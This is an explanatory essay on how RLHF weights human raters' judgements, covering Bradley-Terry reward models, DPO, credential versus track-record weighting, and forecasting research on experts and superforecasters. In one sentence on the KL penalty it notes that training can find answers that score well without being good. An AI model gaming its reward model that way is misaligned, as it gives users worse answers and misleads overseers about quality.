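# Should expert credentials decide how much a human rater's judgement counts in AI training?

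## How human ratings train an AI model and where a rater's weight enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Raters, the people who judge AI answers to train or test a model, typically read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and adjust the model to produce more of the kind of answers raters pick. Because raters differ in what they know, developers also have to decide, deliberately or by default, how much each person's judgement counts. In his research on forecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that credentials predict accuracy poorly, which is a reason to doubt the seemingly obvious approach of weighting raters by their qualifications.

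### From one choice to a trained model

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. After that, they use people's comparisons of answers, mostly for the practical reason that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

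Suppose a user asks whether she can take two drugs together, and the model produces two answers. Answer A is short and advises against the combination unless a doctor adjusts the dose. Answer B is longer and friendlier, and says the two are safe together. A pharmacist prefers A, and three raters with no training in medicine or pharmacy prefer B. Suppose also that it is unclear who is right, because the published evidence on this pair of drugs is thin and the standard references grade the risk differently.

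Raters often score how much better one answer is than another on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers mostly reduce the score to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer before training. "Chosen" means only that the rater judged the answer better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

The developer then fits a reward model, which is a second model trained on human judgements to score AI answers. It is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. To get from choices to scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the two answers have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

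$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the two scores are equal, the probability that a rater picks A is 50%. It is 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if A scores two points higher. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by reducing the total loss, a penalty that for each comparison equals $-\log P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected})$. In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert describes the formula as a useful approximation of how people judge, which worked in early RLHF and has stayed in use.

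The formula has no term for the rater. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that it assumes everyone shares one preference mechanism. If the reward model in the drug case fits only this pair and treats the four choices as separate comparisons, each choice, including the pharmacist's, counts for a quarter of the total. The loss is then smallest when the probability of preferring A is one in four, which puts B about 1.1 points ahead.

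Further training then runs against the scores. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. In symbols, the developer looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \tau \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and unchecked training tends to find answers that score well without being good. This is also why a mistake in the ratings can travel. The reward model scores answers to questions that no rater has ever seen, so if lay raters regularly favour reassuring answers about medicines, reassurance itself may start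 to earn points.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Its loss comes from the same Bradley-Terry formula. Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, comparing each answer's probability with its probability under the starting model.

### Four places where expertise can enter

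The first decision is whom to recruit. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 comparisons. Raters of science and engineering answers needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters of other languages needed fluency. Raters of general questions needed no such qualifications. Agreement was almost the same for science, where a degree was required, as for general questions, with weighted kappas of 0.894 and 0.896 (1 means perfect agreement). But Wang and colleagues attribute the high figures partly to their removal of outlying votes, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the degrees helped.

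Someone then has to match raters to items, since a pharmacist is no expert on poems or tax law. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature whose title means "their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows Katya, a former content marketer. The data company Mercor recruited her for her professional background, but her second assignment was to grade chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Liu, Shi and Sun review more careful statistical methods, which choose the comparison and the rater together to find the pairing that should improve the reward model most. Many of these methods, however, assume that a person is equally reliable on every kind of question.

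Once several people have rated the same item, the developer combines their votes, often without regard to credentials. MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, collects four ratings for each one. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain and two from ordinary crowdworkers, and a simple majority decides the official label. The experts' votes get no extra weight. NVIDIA's procedure gathers three to five ratings, keeps the three that agree most and averages them. In the drug case, that rule would discard the pharmacist's vote as an outlier, though NVIDIA's separate pools make such a mixed panel unlikely. In a weighted vote where each lay rater counts 1 and the pharmacist counts $w$, answer A would win if $w$ exceeded 3.

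The last place is the training loss, where a developer can let some judgements push harder than others. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the plainest version:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_a \text{Reliability}_a \cdot \mathcal{L}_a$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_a$ is the loss from rater $a$'s choices, and the multiplier in front is that rater's weight. In that proposal the weight comes from consistency, for instance whether a person makes the same choice again later or when the wording changes, but a developer could use a credential instead. If the pharmacist in the drug case has a weight of $w$, the best-fitting probability of preferring A is $w/(w+3)$. This probability rises gradually, from 25% at a weight of 1 to 50% at 3 and 75% at 9, whereas a weighted vote would switch to A as soon as $w$ passed 3.

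A related method multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number $\beta$ for each rater. The higher a rater's $\beta$, the more closely their choices follow the underlying quality. When $\beta = 0$, the choices are random and don't change the scores. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a variant that predicts $\beta$ from a rater's background, so a credential could directly affect how much the rater's choices count in training.

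How much this matters in practice is less clear. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) object that standard training treats a 3-to-2 vote exactly like a 5-to-0 vote. They estimated each rater's reliability from the votes alone, used it to work out better labels, and scaled each comparison's loss by how much the reliable raters agreed. A small Llama model trained on MultiPref with ordinary DPO won 43.7% of contests against an older GPT-4 on a benchmark of hard prompts. With the full method, it won 46.6%. It won 45.4% with the better labels alone and 42.5% with the scaled loss alone, which was worse than ordinary DPO. On this one test, most of the gain came from the way they combined the votes into labels.

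A weight is the number that sets how much one rater's judgement counts when several are combined or used in training. Weighting therefore happens only when votes are combined or the loss is scaled. Recruitment and assignment determine whether a judgement exists at all. A person whom nobody hires does have a weight of zero, but developers can and do make hiring and weighting decisions separately. A developer may pay a great deal for pharmacists and then count every vote equally. Evidence that pharmacists are worth hiring is therefore not evidence that one of them should outvote three other people. How large the pharmacist's weight $w$ should be depends on how much more accurate she is than the other three, and on whether those three tend to make the same mistakes.

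### Credentials and track records

A *lay rater* has no formal qualification in the subject being judged, so a tax lawyer is a lay rater of the drug question. A *credentialed expert* has a relevant degree, licence, post or professional record, whatever their measured accuracy. The definition leaves accuracy out because the word "expert" ordinarily implies that a person is good at the task, and whether credentialed raters are good at it is in doubt here.

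If the pharmacist ticked a box marked "pharmacist" when she signed up, she has a *claimed credential*, a qualification that the rater reports and nobody has checked. It becomes a *verified credential* once it has been confirmed against a document, register or employer, for example if the developer looks her up in the professional register. Verification rules out impostors, but it doesn't directly measure how well a real pharmacist compares two chatbot answers.

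A *track record* does measure that, or something close to it, because it is a person's accuracy on earlier questions whose answers are known. Say the pharmacist has judged 200 earlier pairs of answers on settled drug questions and picked the right one 170 times. Her track record is 85%, and the same answers would have earned her 85% if she had never studied pharmacology. A track record also differs from consistency, since a rater can be consistently wrong.

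### Tasks that are hard to check

A rater's track record can only be measured on tasks with known answers, but developers tend to use human ratings where known answers are scarce. A developer can run code against its tests, or compare a sum with the answer key, and train on the result without a rater. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason that human feedback still matters for other tasks. A *hard-to-check task* is one whose correct answer, when the rating is made, is unknown, disputed, or too slow or expensive to establish. The drug question qualifies because the references disagree. A forty-page contract might qualify because a proper check would take a lawyer several days.

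In some tasks, the final answer is easy to check but the reasoning is not. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Meta's test set for reward models, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) used exam questions with official answers, so a program could check AI models' final answers. They then paid specialists $250 an hour to read the reasoning, and dropped about 40% of the remaining examples because flawed reasoning had led to a correct final answer.

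Whether the two drugs harm the patient is a question of fact, even if nobody can settle it this week. Which of two poems is better is, for most purposes, a question of taste, so two raters can disagree without either being mistaken. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, treat this as normal for comparison data, which typically has no "true label" to test a rater against. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that raters recruited to judge facts should have some standing to know them, such as expertise or first-hand knowledge, while those recruited for a poll of a community's views should be representative of it but need no special qualification.

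A single click can combine a judgement about safety with one about clarity. The lay raters may have picked B because it was clearer and kinder, while the pharmacist picked A because of the dose. If so, they didn't disagree about the medicine. Yasunaga and colleagues avoided this problem by asking raters to mark each answer as correct or incorrect as well as to say which was better. Coyne recommends a similar split for training data. If raters answered separate questions about safety and clarity, the pharmacist's licence would be relevant to the safety question but hardly to the clarity one.

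### Who rates for AI developers

Lambert calls the collection of comparison data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and writes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human data and an account of how the developer gathered it. Professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, usually through specialised vendors. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of the judging is now done by other AI models.

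NVIDIA, the partial exception, collected its comparisons from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions through the vendors Scale AI and Translated. Google's contractor GlobalLogic divides its people into "generalist raters" and "super raters", according to a Guardian report that *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes. Google told the newspaper that the ratings help measure its systems and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

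The market has moved towards specialists. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI told its roughly 1,500 data workers to stop their usual work and take tests in subjects such as science, coding and finance. Gazetteer SF reports that xAI dismissed a third of them the next evening and announced a tenfold increase in its specialist team. Gizmodo reports at least 500 dismissals. If the test results decided who stayed, xAI was selecting workers by something closer to a track record than to a diploma.

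Mercor, which supplies professionals to AI laboratories, says about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week, 凤凰网 reports. One applicant, Katya, was questioned about her CV by an AI interviewer, and her job offer required a background check. Such an interview can expose a bluffer but can't by itself verify a credential. Much of the work is writing model answers and detailed marking criteria, and comparing answers is only part of it. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the people who take such work include laid-off corporate professionals, underemployed writers and new holders of advanced degrees who cannot find other jobs.

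## What the forecasting record shows about experts, generalists and the public

Forecasts are a good way to test whether credentials go with accuracy, because they can eventually be checked against what happened. If an economist gives a 70% chance to a recession by next June, anyone can check in July whether there was one. Researchers have compared experts with the general public, with generalists picked for their accuracy, and with other experts whose credentials are weaker or in a neighbouring field, and the results differ a lot. Popular writers often overlook these differences and conclude that experts predict no better than anyone else. In the drug case, the comparison is between a pharmacist and three members of the public, while Tetlock's best-known finding comes mostly from comparing experts with one another.

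### Twenty years of political forecasts

Tetlock began collecting forecasts in the 1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. They included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

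A typical question offered three outcomes. For example, would a country's GDP growth be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%? Would the government come out of the next election weaker, stronger or about the same? The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10, so a 7 meant a 70% chance. Everyone answered some questions in their field and some outside it.

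Tetlock scored the answers on two measures. Calibration compares the probabilities a person gives with how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated expert gives each of fifty outcomes a 10% chance, about five of them should happen. Discrimination measures how well a person separates the events that happen from those that don't. A forecaster who knows that one government in ten falls each year, and says 10% for every government, is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which governments are more likely to fall.

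Accounts of the book disagree about how many forecasts it contains. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) gives some 28,000, *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives about 29,000, and Tschoegl and Armstrong give 82,361. The most likely explanation is that the largest figure counts each probability separately. An expert who spread ten points over three outcomes answered one question but stated three probabilities, and 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450. This explanation rests only on arithmetic, and the fit is rough, so some questions may have had a different number of options. For a question about credentials, the number of people, 284, matters more than the number of forecasts.

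### Chance, formulas and undergraduates

Tetlock's lowest benchmark was a "chimp" that gave each of the three outcomes a one-in-three chance. Gardner and Tetlock write that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than the chimp, and slightly less accurate than a formula that always predicted more of the same. Statistical models did far better than either the experts or the formula. The experts did poorly partly because they were overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when they were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time.

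People often misreported Tetlock's finding that experts did "slightly better than chance" as "no better than chance". Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) complain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers eager to expose false expertise exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had deliberately picked hard and controversial questions. The book's appendix describes a rule against bothering the experts too often with "dumb questions", and Caplan took this to exclude whatever a field already agrees on. Collins adds that the fixed answer ranges helped the chimp's random guesses by ruling out absurd predictions, such as growth of a million per cent. These points make the experts' near-tie with chance less damning, but they don't explain why the extrapolation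 formula, which was tested on the same questions and ranges, still did better than the average expert.

Caplan's objection matters a good deal for comparisons with the public, though. Leaving out questions that every economist would get right and most other people would get wrong hides the advantage that economists have. Disputed questions can show that experts overreach at the edge of their knowledge, but not how much they know that other people don't.

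The book's one comparison with people who lacked professional knowledge used Berkeley undergraduates as stand-ins for unsophisticated forecasters. They did far worse than the experts, even on questions that Caplan thinks were biased against the experts. Collins calls the undergraduates' performance "truly woeful" and remarks that commentary on the book rarely mentions it.

Experts don't always forecast better than undergraduates. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academics who study decision-making to forecast the results of an experiment in which people earned rewards for quickly pressing two keys on a keyboard. The experiment had 15 versions, each with a different incentive. Undergraduates, MBA students, PhD students and an online sample made the same forecasts. Pope (2017), in *Devin G. Pope says expert advice isn't always better*, recounts that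 the academics did fairly well but, by several measures, no better than the students or other non-experts. One plausible reason is that anyone who has had a job knows something about what makes people work harder, while few undergraduates have comparable experience of Soviet politics or Latin American inflation.

### More and less credentialed experts

Experts forecasting in their own field barely beat the people Tetlock called "dilettantes", and this finding did the most to discredit credentials. Readers naturally took the dilettantes to be well-read amateurs. Tschoegl and Armstrong call them "informed non-experts", and the publisher of Tetlock (2017), the new edition of *Expert Political Judgment*, refers to "well-informed laity".

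*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022) disputes that Tetlock's "dilettantes" were laypeople. (Arb is a research consultancy, and "technicalities" is a forum name.) Arb checked the book and reported that its main experiment compared PhD experts with other PhD experts working outside their precise area, and that Tetlock doesn't define "dilettante" until the last appendix. The experiment therefore compared something like a specialist in Russian politics with a specialist in African politics, on a question about Russia. In the drug case, the nearest equivalent would be comparing a pharmacist with a heart surgeon. If those two were about equally accurate, we would still know very little about how either compares with a tax lawyer.

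Collins reports that these professionals' accuracy did not vary with years of experience or with whether the question lay in their own field. Specialist knowledge raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Gardner and Tetlock report that qualifications, political ideology and access to classified information also made no difference. They conclude that accuracy stops improving at roughly the level of an attentive reader of good newspapers, and that the extra predictive value of PhDs and professorships is "disconcertingly close to zero".

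The 2005 data support the part of that conclusion about seniority better than the part about degrees. A sample in which nearly everyone has a doctorate provides little evidence about people without one. Within the group, a further credential added little. But everyone in it had already passed several filters, and their lead over the undergraduates suggests that those filters, or the years of following politics that came with them, had some value.

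How people thought did predict their accuracy. Tetlock borrowed the labels "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, usually with great confidence, whereas foxes draw on many sources and often say "however". Foxes scored better on both calibration and discrimination. They also changed their minds more readily when events surprised them. Collins reports that foxes moved their beliefs about 59% as far as probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

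The foxes' open-mindedness helped them on plain questions but was something of a liability when they had vivid scenarios to consider. Tetlock asked some experts to split a question, such as whether Canada would break up, into many detailed scenarios and give each a probability. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the foxes' came to 2.09 on average. After they adjusted the numbers to add up to 1, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

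In a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte writes that people who did well on short-term forecasts also did well on longer-term ones and on questions outside their own field. This is early evidence for using track records, since a person's score on one set of questions helps predict their score on another.

When several people answer, however, it also matters whether their errors cancel out. The hedgehogs' average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes'. Averaging helped the hedgehogs more because their mistakes were extreme and lay in opposite directions, so an optimist's error cancelled a pessimist's. Their average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes. A group of poor forecasters can therefore produce a decent average forecast, provided its members don't all make the same mistake.

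### When specialists did better

One part of the original project took until 2022 to resolve. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked some participants how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which countries' borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers with the Brier score, which for a single event is

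$$(f - x)^2$$

where $f$ is the probability the forecaster gave and $x$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives 90% to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

On nuclear weapons, the specialists averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057, a difference too large to be easily explained by chance. Most of the specialists' advantage came from distinguishing the likely countries from the unlikely ones. They also overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons less than the others did, although the researchers had worried that they would exaggerate a danger that made their field look important. On borders, the two groups effectively tied, with the specialists averaging 0.097 and the others 0.092. Border questions were harder for everyone, and errors grew with the length of the forecast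 about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear questions.

The samples were small, with only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counting as nuclear specialists. The researchers say the study is better for starting conversations than for settling them. It is still a useful exception, because it again compares professionals and the specialists were more accurate in one of the two fields. The forecasters had also classified themselves. In 1997 they rated their own expertise on a five-point scale and were asked to choose the top two points only if they had written on the subject, but nobody seems to have checked. In the terms used for raters, that is a claimed credential, and it predicted accuracy for nuclear weapons but not for borders.

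### How the Good Judgment Project found its superforecasters

The experts in Tetlock's 2005 study had little reason to try hard, because he had promised them anonymity and there were no public winners. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a competition in which five research teams recruited forecasters and combined their predictions however they liked. The questions were about world events, mostly between a month and a year ahead. One was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. IARPA tried to choose questions for which a reasonable probability estimate lay between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

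IARPA's forecasting tournament used the unweighted average of a crowd of forecasters as its benchmark. Tetlock (2015) recalls in *Edge Master Class 2015* that IARPA thought beating this benchmark by 20% in the first year and 50% in the fourth would be ambitious. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. In its second year, the averaged forecasts of its best people already beat the fourth-year goal.

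Those people were the superforecasters, the most accurate 2% of the project's forecasters, whom it put into elite teams of 12 at the end of each year. Degrees and job titles played no part in the selection. One superforecaster, Bill Flack, was a retired irrigation specialist from the US Department of Agriculture in Nebraska who had never published on world politics. Tetlock likes to compare him with the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman. He argues that nobody can know which of them is the better forecaster, because Friedman's columns say that things "could" or "might" happen and so can't be scored. When the project invited well-known commentators to take part, more than 90% declined.

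Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues report that the top 2% of forecasters did not fall back towards the average from one year to the next, as they would be expected to if they had mostly been lucky. Some of the experts whom the project consulted had predicted such a decline. The result is strong evidence that forecasting skill is real and that a track record can identify it. It is weaker evidence of how much selection alone contributed to their later success, because these superforecasters also had talented teammates and a flattering title. The researchers acknowledged that they still had to test how ordinary forecasters would have done with the same advantages.

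The project randomly assigned its forecasters to different working conditions, which let the researchers estimate where its lead over the other programmes came from. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for roughly 10% of that lead. Training people to avoid common biases gave about another 10%, and teams or prediction markets gave a further 10% over working alone. Better statistical methods of combining the forecasts added 35% over a plain average. These figures have different baselines, so they can't simply be added together, but the combining methods seem to have mattered more than any of the other changes.

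The main trick is called extremising. Tetlock explains it with the advisers who told President Obama how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Pakistan. Suppose every adviser says 75%. If they all have the same information, the answer is 75%. But if one has seen satellite pictures, another has intercepted phone calls and a third has a spy on the ground, their evidence is separate and the combined probability should be higher. A simple version of the method converts the average forecast into odds and raises them to a power. For example, a power of 2 turns odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1, which raises the probability from 75% to 90%. The right power depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, and the project could estimate it because it had hundreds of questions with known outcomes.

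The tournament compared the project with an unweighted crowd and with other research teams, but not with subject experts. It showed that forecasters' measured accuracy persists over time. People mostly infer that superforecasters also beat credentialed experts from a separate claim about intelligence analysts.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the tournament's top forecasters had performed about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. Books, news stories and academic papers have repeated the figure, usually citing a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and colleagues. The study compared the Good Judgment Project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, in which intelligence staff with security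 clearances traded on the likelihood of future events.

Goldstein and colleagues found that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, with an average error score of 0.15 against the market's 0.23. But the method drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as a few dozen superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with a record of accuracy, relevant expertise or a promising psychological profile, then moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. The researchers chose it from about twenty methods after seeing the results, though several others came within 2% of it.

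A March 2022 review by technicalities and colleagues first described the winning side as superforecasters. A commenter, Tim Oliver, objected that the pool included everyone in the project's survey group. Yagudin replied that a 2017 article by Mellers, Tetlock and others had described the study as a win for superforecasters. Arb then wrote to Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. A representative confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters, and the reviewers corrected their post.

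Two of the company's executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, then wrote that they have no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst, and that they don't know where Ignatius got his figure. Fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when his column appeared, so he can't have been reporting the finished study. The closest comparison available is indirect. One year, the mixed-pool method beat the analysts' prediction market, and the next year a prediction market of superforecasters did about as well as that method. The superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts' market too, but the questions and the year were different.

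Beating the analysts' market doesn't show that the volunteers were better forecasters than the analysts, because the two groups' forecasts were combined differently. The review describes other comparisons by Goldstein and colleagues. When the project's volunteers traded in their own prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. The volunteers therefore came out ahead, level or behind depending on the method used to combine their forecasts, and much of the famous 30% lead is probably due to the algorithm.

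It is also unclear how expert the analysts were on the questions they answered. Intelligence analysts specialise, and a commenter on the review pointed out that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the rouble. Trading was voluntary, and some analysts may have treated it as a break from their real work.

A fair test would give a crowd of selected generalists and a crowd of subject experts the same questions and combine each crowd's answers in the same way. In a review of the evidence, technicalities and colleagues found only one study that did this, an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues, in which the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. In the study they considered best, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. The reviewers were 99% confident that good forecasters beat the general public, but said that surprisingly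 few studies compare good forecasters with experts. They gave a 40% chance that expertise matters more in technical fields such as machine learning.

In a later comment, Yagudin quoted a new paper on how to spot accurate forecasters early. The researchers found that asking people about their expertise did not help predict who would be consistently accurate. They could predict this better from how people updated their forecasts, how they scored on tests of reasoning, and how close their answers were to the consensus. This is some of the most direct evidence against relying on what forecasters claim about themselves, although it concerns people who had already volunteered to forecast.

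### Experts, superforecasters and the public on the same questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a cleaner comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. They answered 172 questions about artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, argued with each other and earned rewards for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had resolved. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

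Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations above the least accurate, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In a normal distribution, that is the distance from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. A separate sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at around the 3rd percentile.

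This is the best evidence that experts can be roughly level with selected generalists and far ahead of the public on the same set of questions. A finding that experts are no better than superforecasters therefore doesn't show that they are no better than ordinary people. Participants had months of discussion and a reason to try hard, so some of their lead over the public may come from effort and from reading other people's arguments. Subject knowledge can't explain all of it, because superforecasters had the same lead and usually have no credentials in the subject.

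Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, which suits such formulas. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the participant groups. For these questions, combining several forecasts mattered much more than which group a forecaster came from. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend formula.

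The groups did differ on AI. Four of the resolved questions asked how soon AI systems would reach certain results, including on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. AI progressed faster than either group had expected.

| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
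|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these were four yes-or-no questions, the experts' probabilities would give an average Brier score of about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82 (lower is better). The experts did better, but both groups were confidently wrong and did worse than someone answering 50% every time, who would have scored 0.25.

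The experts may have done better on the AI questions because they understood AI better. The Arb reviewers had suspected that subject knowledge might help in a fast-moving technical field. Or the experts may simply be more optimistic about technology in their own fields, which helps when the technology advances quickly. Four AI questions, all of which came out in the same direction, can't separate these explanations. The climate questions make the second one plausible, because the experts again expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did, and progress was slow. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters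 and 0.60 million from experts.

The organisers had also hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views on long-term dangers to trust, but it didn't help much. The most and least accurate participants held similar views about the risks humanity faces by 2100, and the correlations between accuracy and those views were close to zero. People who are accurate on short-term questions may well be more accurate on long-term ones too, but their track records don't settle which of them to believe when they disagree with each other as much as inaccurate people do.

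The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked how well the best AI model would do on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early. A reader noted that the section had only 15 problems, so 14% means solving roughly two of them and 33% means solving five. Experts and superforecasters on the panel mostly give similar forecasts, but where they disagree, the experts again tend to expect faster progress.

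## Four views on whose ratings should count for more

People who collect or study ratings give roughly four answers to what a developer should do with the pharmacist's vote, and the forecasting record doesn't settle which is right: give credentialed experts more weight, weight everyone by measured accuracy, count everyone equally, or keep the votes of people who judge by different standards separate. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, and much of the disagreement is about which tasks each one suits. The views are easiest to compare on the same four votes. The pharmacist voted for answer A, which warns against combining the two drugs, and the three lay raters voted for answer B, which calls the combination safe.

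### Credentials should count

Supporters of credentials argue that people without training can't see some errors. An answer can read well and still leave out a warning, and a rater notices the gap only if she knows that the warning belongs there. Raters who miss the error still vote, based on things they can see, such as clarity and tone. Their votes then measure how well the answer reads, which is little help to someone deciding whether to take two pills. Supporters add that a degree or licence is often the only sign of training a developer can see before hiring a rater. They conclude that when nobody can check an answer, the credentialed expert's judgement should count for more. Coyne treats the correctness of a medication dose as a plain matter of fact, and his argument allows a developer to exclude raters without the relevant expertise.

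Developers and benchmark makers mostly act on this view when they recruit. In their paper on HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues argue that difficult and varied tasks need specialist raters. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists despite having the strongest models, which suggests that the data is worth paying for. By June 2026 xAI's human data team included hundreds of experts in subjects from finance to science, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). OpenAI relied on industry experts for *GDPval* (2025), a test of how well AI models do economically valuable work.

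Health benchmarks often publish their clinicians' credentials. *WHBench* (2026), a test of AI answers about women's health, lists its clinicians' degrees and years of experience, and four to six of them answered each question without seeing one another's replies. In its scoring, a model loses five points for failing a safety criterion but only one for failing a formatting criterion, so good presentation can't make up for dangerous advice.

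Some people would rather test raters than rely on their credentials. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) offer a good reply in *ProfBench*, NVIDIA's test of professional work in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. They point out that doctoral candidates must make an original contribution that other people value, as well as pass exams. They use this to explain why exam questions are a poor test of AI models, but it applies to raters too. A quiz on settled drug facts may miss the judgement that a pharmacist has built up over years of awkward cases. NVIDIA looked for people with a PhD, an MBA or equivalent work experience, but still made them pass a test of their expertise before they could start. Of the 38 who took part, 17 had a PhD and seven an MBA.

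In the drug case, a developer who took this view would either ask only pharmacists or give the pharmacist a weight above 3, which is enough for A to win. The argument supports raising her weight but doesn't establish by how much, because a person can notice things that others miss and still often be wrong about them. The recruiters don't provide a number either. They use credentials to decide who may rate, and NVIDIA then counts its specialists' votes equally.

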